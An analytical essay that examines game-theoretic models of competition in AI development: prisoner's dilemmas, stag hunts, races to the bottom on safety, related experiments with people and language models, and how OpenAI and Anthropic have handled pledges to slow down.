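*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) turns the argument into a model. The paper comes from the Rand Corporation, where Flood and Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two countries each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country at the baseline pace has a probability *x*, less than one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war.

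If a country's rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises the country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both countries keeping to the baseline pace is also an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt.

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 0.3, accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 80, or 16. If accelerating costs 10, both countries accelerate. If it costs 20, each would keep to the baseline pace if it expected the other to do so.

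The title of the Rand report describes only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries agree about the risks and can check on each other. But in a version of the game with many rounds, they find that restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings large benefits along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because a country that cheats then has more to lose.

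Neither version includes the option of stopping. Some country always builds AGI, and cooperation just means building it at the ordinary pace.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another Rand analyst, Root (2026), began with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. The rivalry got worse when the model included new superweapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes, but adding risks to human survival could make cooperation possible.

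### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) showed how the risk of disaster can change the game. She began with an arms race that is a prisoner's dilemma, in which building costs 1 unit and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then added a 50% chance that, if anyone builds, both sides lose 10 instead. Building alone now brings −1 on average, both building brings −6 each, and holding back alone brings −10. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does, which makes the game a stag hunt. With her numbers, this change happens at a risk of 45%, and above 90% neither side gains by building, even if the other builds.

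In August 2026 a philosophy teacher developed the idea in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it. Winning the race safely is worth W, losing it to a rival that keeps control is worth −W, and loss of control is worth −D to both sides. If neither builds, nothing changes. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. In the notation for two-player games, the payoffs are:

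- R = 0 (neither races)
- T = (1 − *q*)W − *q*D (racing alone)
- P = −*q*D (both race)
- S = −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D (holding back alone)

W drops out of P because a side in a mutual race is as likely to lose W as to gain it.

If there is any risk, R is greater than P, so both sides prefer neither racing to both racing. P is greater than S unless disaster is certain, so each side prefers to race if the other does. The type of game therefore depends on whether T is greater than R. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint if (1 − *q*)W is greater than *q*D, or equivalently if *q* is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it.

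With W = 10 and D = 90, the threshold is 10%.

| Risk of loss of control | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt |

The threshold falls as disaster gets worse relative to the prize. Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing quoted in the post, argued that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the risk well above 50%. In this model, the threshold is that high only if loss of control is no worse than losing to a rival. If loss of control is 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%.

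### How much trust a pause requires

According to the post, a deal to hold back is feasible above the threshold, at least in game-theoretic terms, because neither side would gain by breaking it. But a stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both sides race, so they may never reach the deal.

Racing raises a side's chance of winning, which improves its prospects by (1 − *q*)W whatever the rival does. It adds the expected harm *q*D only if the rival would have paused, since a racing rival creates that danger anyway. If a side thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, racing adds an expected harm of *p* × *q*D, so pausing is better only if *p* is greater than (1 − *q*)W/(*q*D).

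| Risk of loss of control | Confidence needed before pausing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |

A government that puts the risk at 12% and is 75% sure its rival will stop would therefore race, even though it would prefer that both stop and would not want to cheat if they did.

According to the post, the threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, but the confidence needed does. At a 20% risk, a side needs to be 44% sure that its rival will hold back if losing is worth −10, 62% sure if it is worth −30, and 81% sure if it is worth −100. The prospect of an intolerable loss therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make a race much more likely, as the threat of conquest did in Jervis's account of disarmament.

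### When one side is ahead

In the models above the two sides are evenly matched. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. Their four possible outcomes depend on how costly a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely:

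- **Preemption:** both states race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Trust:** each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause, whatever the other does.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

Under their formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest both race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. They are in the Trust game when the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, and both pause when it is greater. If uncertainty about the technology doubles in the model, haste brings less of an advantage, and the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

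Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, happens only when the gap between them is large. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader would pause whatever the laggard did, because it would probably win without the extra speed. The laggard would race, because racing while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

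In this model, though, a state that pauses can still win. If both pause, one of them safely ends up with superintelligence, so the pair loses nothing by pausing. The results are more relevant to a choice between careful and reckless development than to a ban, although Roussel and colleagues present them as a case for a moratorium. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

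They accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but think there will be more as people begin to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against a victory over its main rival.

### Is winning worth what racers assume?

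A smaller prize also favours restraint. In the LessWrong model, reducing the prize (W) from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that whoever is first will dominate the rest. Dominance may require being many steps ahead, and a rival only one step behind may be able to defend itself.

A long lead may be hard to get. Followers can copy a leader's methods or train on its models' output, and may be able to steal the models themselves. When Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025, experts generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. A government that expected to lose might also sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres.

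AI that rapidly improved itself could still give its developer a long lead. But the developer would also be more likely to lose control of it, and would not win the race if that happened.

Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons is also open to doubt. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons why even a superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear state. Governments can keep their command systems off outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would invite retaliation. Nobody can test either view in advance, so governments may act on the more frightening one.

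Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reflect these arguments by lowering their payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of its dangers, and their payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table, a country does better by racing if its rival races and equally well either way if its rival holds back, so even slight doubt that the rival will hold back would still be a reason to race.

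Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger point is that a country's choice affects its rival's. Racing may convince the rival that restraint is hopeless, whereas negotiation, verification and threats of sanctions may persuade it to stop racing. They also note that extinction might be much worse than their payoffs imply, which would make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

The fact that rivals are already moving fast does not prove that speed is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before enemy cities do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

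### What the builders say about the risk

Some people at AI companies have estimated the danger. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within a decade was over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

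Other leaders give vaguer estimates. The LessWrong post quotes Altman as saying the risk is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as calling it "probably non-negligible". Hassabis's colleague Lila Ibrahim told Fortune (2026) that the risk was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

A survey by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 asked researchers to estimate the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people contacted replied.

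The threshold formula gives the value of D/W above which each estimate would imply a stag hunt.

| Estimate | Source | Stag hunt if disaster is worse than winning is good by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Amodei | 3 |
| 20% | Musk's upper figure | 4 |
| 10% | Median researcher in the 2024 survey | 9 |
| 5% | For comparison | 19 |

If disaster means extinction, a factor of 3 or 4 seems a modest requirement. Someone who accepts that factor and Amodei's figure can consistently say that they will race because they expect others to, but not that racing is best whatever the others do. Amodei's call for a shared speed limit fits the stag hunt.

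However, none of these figures is quite an estimate of *q*, the risk if somebody builds superintelligence. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include misuse by people as well as loss of control. An overall forecast also allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence or that governments step in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but expects humanity to rally as it rises. In his view, *q* might be much higher than the risk people will end up facing.

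Estimates of the chance of AI doom also vary enormously. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20% but calls all such numbers wild guesses. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that forecasters are normally judged by whether their predictions come true, which nobody can do with extinction. He also reports that a panel of AI forecasting systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%.

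### Changing the assumptions

In the LessWrong model, pausing means giving up only the chance to win. But if superintelligence would cure diseases, a permanent pause would also mean giving up the cures. Suppose safe superintelligence would bring each side 10 units of such benefits, whoever built it, with W and D still at 10 and 90. Below a risk of 10%, both sides would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, which is a deadlock. Between 10% and 18%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and only above 18% in a stag hunt. A pause of a few years would delay the benefits instead of ending them, so it would change the thresholds less.

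The two sides may also disagree about the risk, in which case the side with the lower estimate determines whether both race. If one side estimates the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race because it expects the first to.

Overconfidence can have the same effect even if both sides are worried. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would. Suppose each developer puts the risk at 5% if it wins and 30% if its rival does. Each then expects a payoff of 5 from racing alone, 0 from mutual restraint, −14.5 from a mutual race and −34 from holding back alone. Both are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each puts the average risk at 17.5%, well above the 10% threshold.

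Developers find it harder to trust each other to pause when there are more of them. A developer that puts the risk at 12% would pause if it had one rival that was 90% likely to pause. With four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them pause falls to 66%, so racing becomes the better choice. Coming second may hurt less in a race between companies than in one between hostile states, but founders and investors may still care a lot about winning.

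The LessWrong model also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, because it could defeat or prevent any later one. If a losing developer's system could still escape control, each extra builder would add to the danger. Suppose both sides build in a mutual race, and each system has an independent risk *q*. With W = 10 and D = 90, pausing is then better than racing, even against a rival that races, if *q* is above about 11%. At 20%, a mutual race is worth −32.4 and pausing alone is worth −26. However, two developers that use similar methods might fail together, and then the second would add less risk.

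That version would support Geoffrey Irving's view that AI companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about one half, told Reuters this, according to SMARTmania.

Finally, in this model neither side can see what the other is doing in time to react. If each side instead had an even chance of noticing that its rival was racing while it could still catch up, a secret race would become a mutual one half the time. The threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%, and at a risk of 12% the confidence a side needs before pausing would fall from 81% to 41%.

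Aschenbrenner's doubts about a treaty are strongest if a lead of a few months is decisive. For the treaty to hold, each side would then have to detect a secret project within a few months and still have the chips, staff and electricity to restart its own.

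## Does competition make AI developers spend less on safety?

In most of the models in the last section, each developer chose between racing and pausing. A developer that keeps building must still decide how long to test an AI system before releasing it, and how many staff and chips to give to safety research. If safety work takes time and coming first brings most of the reward, each developer may cut that work a little to get ahead, and the others may cut as much to catch up. People who worry about this call it a race to the bottom.

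### A toy race

In a hypothetical race to build a powerful AI system, each of several firms picks a speed *x* between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of finishing first is its own speed divided by the sum of all the firms' speeds. If it wins, its system works safely with probability 1 − *x* and causes a disaster with probability *x*. A firm gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for any other result.

In equilibrium, each of *n* firms chooses a speed of (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1). With two firms, that speed is one third, so the risk of disaster is 33% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.33. A firm with no rivals would go as slowly as it could and face almost no risk.

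Both firms would gain by slowing down together. If each chose a speed of 0.1, each would get a payoff of 0.45. But either could then raise its own payoff to 0.54 by speeding up to about 0.23, which would give it a 70% chance of finishing first and reduce the other's payoff to 0.27. As in a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone would not keep them at 0.1.

In this version, a disaster is no worse for a firm than losing the race. Suppose instead that if any firm causes a disaster, every firm loses ten times the value of a safe win.

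| Firms | Risk if a disaster is no worse than losing | Risk if a disaster costs every firm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 44% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 47% | 7.6% |
| Very many | Near 50% | Near 8.3% |

Fear of disaster makes the firms much more careful, but the risk still nearly doubles as their number grows. A firm's care matters only if it wins, and it probably won't win against many competitors. The firms don't take harm to outsiders into account, so that harm affects neither column.

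Shared harm restrains racers in some models but not in others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all the racers equally, so it cancels out of each one's decision to race. The harm does affect firms' choices in the toy race, because each firm decides how dangerous its own system will be.

### Does another competitor add to the danger?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind of race. Each team has a random level of ability, between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its safety level is the probability that its system works, and if the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

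The teams also vary in hostility, which is how much they mind losing. A team with a hostility of 0 does not care who builds the system as long as it works, while a team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the model's formulas with a maximum ability of 2, so ability can count for up to twice as much as cutting corners.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if nobody knows any team's ability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
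|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams raises the risk in this model. More teams also raise it, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. With a maximum ability of 5 and a hostility of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

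Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more general exception. In his model, every player ends up with a working system, and the least restrained player sets the risk for everybody. Two players are the worst case, as long as they fear a catastrophe more than they value winning. Suppose a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, a player's chance of winning is proportional to how far it loosens its limits, and each bit of loosening adds equally to the risk. By Polborn's formula, the lowest risk that players can sustain is about 2.3% with two players and 1.5% with five. The risk is lower with five because loosening limits adds just as much danger but improves a player's chance of winning by less.

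However, maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium in this model. Once one player has dropped all its limits, the others cannot reduce the risk by keeping theirs, and doing so only makes them less likely to win.

So the effect of another competitor depends partly on whether a system that loses the race can still cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the first system can, as might be true in a race to superintelligence. Polborn assumes that later systems can too, which seems closer to the present AI industry, where several companies sell competing models.

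A later model, in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), supports the more familiar view that competition reduces spending on safety. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

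### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which a firm expects to lose from reaching AGI but races anyway. Below that size, the firm expects to gain.

Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely, but any firm that builds it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every firm would lose 100. The firm that builds AGI first can expect to gain 8 from it and lose 20 from the risk of disaster, a net loss of 12. If a rival builds it first, the firm can expect to lose 20, because it faces the same risk without the possible gain. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be first.

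The second version of the toy race produces a milder form of the same trap. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.04. With three, each expects to lose 0.26, but a firm that dropped out while the other two kept racing at the same speed would expect to lose 0.57.

Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where he is dean, that firms in this position may support regulation for their own benefit, because common rules reduce the pressure to match their rivals. This would explain how a company's leaders could sincerely ask for rules while investing billions in going faster. But a firm that wanted rules to keep out newcomers might make the same request, so the request alone does not show that a particular leader is sincere.

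The critical market size also affects what a government should do about chips and other resources. In the model, giving each firm more of them always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical size, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make each system riskier in a small market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. That would also give a few companies more market power, and nothing in the model implies that governments would choose the most careful ones.

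A firm may also gain by publicly committing to go slower. In the first version of the toy race, if one of two firms could bind itself to a speed of 0.28, its rival's best response would be to slow from 0.33 to 0.32. The risk would fall from 33% to 30%, and the committed firm's payoff would rise from 0.333 to about 0.337, while its rival's would rise to 0.363. The gain is small and goes mostly to the rival. The promise also has to be one the firm cannot take back, unlike a safety policy it can rewrite, because once the rival had slowed, the firm would do better by speeding up again.

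### What rivals know about each other

In the table from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is. Teams that know they are in a close race take more risks to win it. This seems to be an argument against using, for AI, the kind of inspections and data exchanges that helped nuclear powers limit their arsenals.

Information plays a different role in a more recent model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which examines when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without a government requiring it. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the firms can develop AI faster than that. While the leading firm's AI is too advanced for safety research to handle, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with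 its rival's, and each firm can change speed at any time in response to the other.

The outcome depends on how the danger compares with two amounts of forgone profit growth. Suppose a firm working at full speed raises its own profits by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms could. Firms that slow to the pace of safety research together then give up about 10% a year in profit growth. A firm that slows alone gives up about 20%. If the risk of disaster from outrunning safety research is the same however far ahead the firms get, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three cases:

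- **Below about 10% a year:** the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe pace.
- **Between 10% and 20% a year:** they may settle into either racing or the safe pace.
- **Above 20% a year:** the safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the first case, where the risk of disaster is 8% a year, the two firms are in a deadlock: they would rather both race than both slow down. Most people outside the firms would presumably find that risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their profits, and note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back. The middle case is much like a stag hunt.

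AI companies often use models internally that the public has not seen. In the example above, a firm that raced in secret for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In the middle case, firms may keep to the safe pace only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

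Information about rivals has different effects in the two models because rivals have different opportunities to use it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can speed up in response to a rival, and expecting that response discourages the rival from speeding up first. This model probably describes AI companies better, since they release new systems several times a year and watch each other closely. Armstrong and colleagues' model may become more relevant if a single breakthrough could decide the race.

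### When competition rewards care

In all these models, care slows a firm down and brings it no customers. Most industries are different. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which lists several reasons for a company to make its products safe even if it cares only about profit. Customers will pay more for a safe product, accidents damage a company's reputation, victims can sue, and regulators can impose penalties. Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

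Liability can greatly reduce the risk of disaster in the toy race. If the firm that causes a disaster must pay damages worth four times a safe win, the risk with two firms falls from 33% to under 7%. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and a large enough disaster might leave no courts to collect damages. If the courts could collect only as much as a safe win is worth, the risk would fall only to 17%.

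Askell and colleagues expected these incentives for safety to be weaker for AI than for most products. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and in 2019 even developers could measure safety only roughly. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Rules for AI are also hard to write well, and a company can move to another country to escape them.

The effect of competition on safety may depend on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many types of accident, because safety and product quality are hard to separate. For example, a business will not keep paying for an AI agent that deletes its files. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings in much less revenue, since customers may never notice the difference. The paper argues that AI companies neglect research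 into such catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are some evidence of neglect, but they don't show how much testing the same firms would have done without rivals.

Competition can make companies release AI systems too early, but it can also make them wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or test it privately first. The firm that releases first wins more of the market, which can push both to release too early. This is more likely if their systems are similar, because a firm that waits and finds its own system safe will probably face a strong rival whose system is safe too. But when private tests are unreliable, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its mistakes. Both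 may then wait even when they would have earned more in total by releasing immediately.

Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability would give a single firm the right incentive. If customers gain two dollars for every dollar of the firm's profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm it causes. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm and receive only a third of the benefit. When two firms compete, the right level of liability is not enough, because each still gains by going first. The model assumes that a firm can stop further harm by withdrawing an unsafe system, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI system that people can no longer control.

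The advantage of going first may also be smaller than developers believe. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers can learn from the leader's experience, and that some business researchers think the benefits of coming later often outweigh those of being first. If so, a firm would lose little by taking more care. Askell and colleagues also note that AI development may be a race with no finish line, in which a leader who is well ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The danger would then be greatest when several companies are close together.

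### Testing the idea on people

Companies rarely publish enough about their spending to show how competition affects it, so some researchers have turned to experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simple race in pairs, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players did not know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

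A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 45% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. But people chose unsafe development about equally often in both groups, and those who liked gambles were no more likely to choose it. The researchers added the 10% group later.

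The rules may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always played safe, a single unsafe move was enough to win, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% risk of a setback. Making that one move earned about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and sharing the prize. A high maximum risk therefore gave players good reason to limit unsafe moves, but not to avoid them altogether.

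Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which the paper's title refers to, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, being ahead seems, if anything, to have made another unsafe move slightly more likely.

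The experiment also leaves out the main feature of a collective-action failure, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful if most of the harm fell on others. The results suggest that one competitor's carelessness can make another careless, which is part of the race-to-the-bottom argument. But since every player had a rival, they cannot show whether competition caused the carelessness in the first place.

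### Testing it on language models

In August 2026 a group that included both of those researchers repeated the game with seven language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with the human players over the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
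| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, another version of Gemini, fell between the last two. People varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of strategies. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Among the models tested for this, describing the company's head as very fond of risk instead of very cautious raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points.

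The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence of how much any of these models prioritizes safety, and even weaker evidence of how the companies that built them behave.

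The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added, but the payoffs changed too, so we can't tell from these races whether an extra competitor adds to the danger.

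## What have AI companies and governments done when they could have slowed down?

AI companies have had several chances to hold back, and what they did is better evidence than games played by volunteers or chatbots. Their leaders have usually cited competition as the reason for continuing. The first example dates from before OpenAI existed, when the competitor was Google.

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the world's top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up pay if the project succeeded. Musk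 replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation", according to court records in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

Altman's reasoning resembles Rotblat's in 1939, with Google in place of Germany. But Rotblat wanted nobody to use the bomb, while Altman did not say whether he would have preferred that nobody build AI. In one line, he dismissed the possibility of stopping, and he did not suggest asking Google to slow down.

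Altman's email was private, so he was not trying to impress the public, but he was trying to win over Musk, who feared Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In a 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever, another founder, acknowledged Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared the worry, but objected that the company structure under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The fear that the wrong person would control AGI had justified founding OpenAI, and within two years it was dividing the founders.

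People also used the argument that AI would "happen anyway" to justify founding more companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Each new company made it a little more likely that AI would be built even if another company stopped.

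### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic went further than most rivals in saying when it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what its models could do. For example, a model that could help someone make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if their abilities improved faster than the safeguards.

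Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The announcement by Anthropic (2026) does not mention the removal, but it gives three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests do not show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.
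- **Politics.** Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A Rand report found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Only part of this is a collective-action problem. Nobody could say for certain that a model had crossed a threshold, and that would be true even if Anthropic had no rivals. A company without rivals would also need the government's help to keep out foreign spies, but it could wait for that help, while Anthropic would fall behind if it waited. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition more weight. He told Time that month that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors continued.

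The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm requirements with public goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and adds a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Anthropic still promises to delay development if the danger is serious and it believes it has a significant lead. A company that far ahead loses the least by waiting, since it can stop for a while and still come first.

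Anthropic says in its defence that the old policy achieved a good deal before the change. It led the company to build filters against biological and chemical weapons, which went into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require something similar. On this view, the policy worked because others followed it, and few would have followed a company that dropped out of the race.

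The obvious criticism is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the levels where the requirements became hardest. In the toy race between two firms, a promise to go slower helped because the rival knew the firm could not take it back. Competition was probably a real reason for Anthropic's change, but the company could and did take back its pledge, so a rival could never have safely relied on it.

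### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the safety framework it updated in 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

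The clause does little to deter the first careless release, although it resembles the threat of retaliation that helped hold arms treaties together. If a country cheated and its rival resumed building missiles, those missiles endangered the country that had cheated. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a careless rival, most of the extra harm falls on the public, and the rival may lose nothing. If every company had such a clause, a single careless release could loosen the rules at all of them, though the condition about staying more protective than the rival limits how far the rules can slip.

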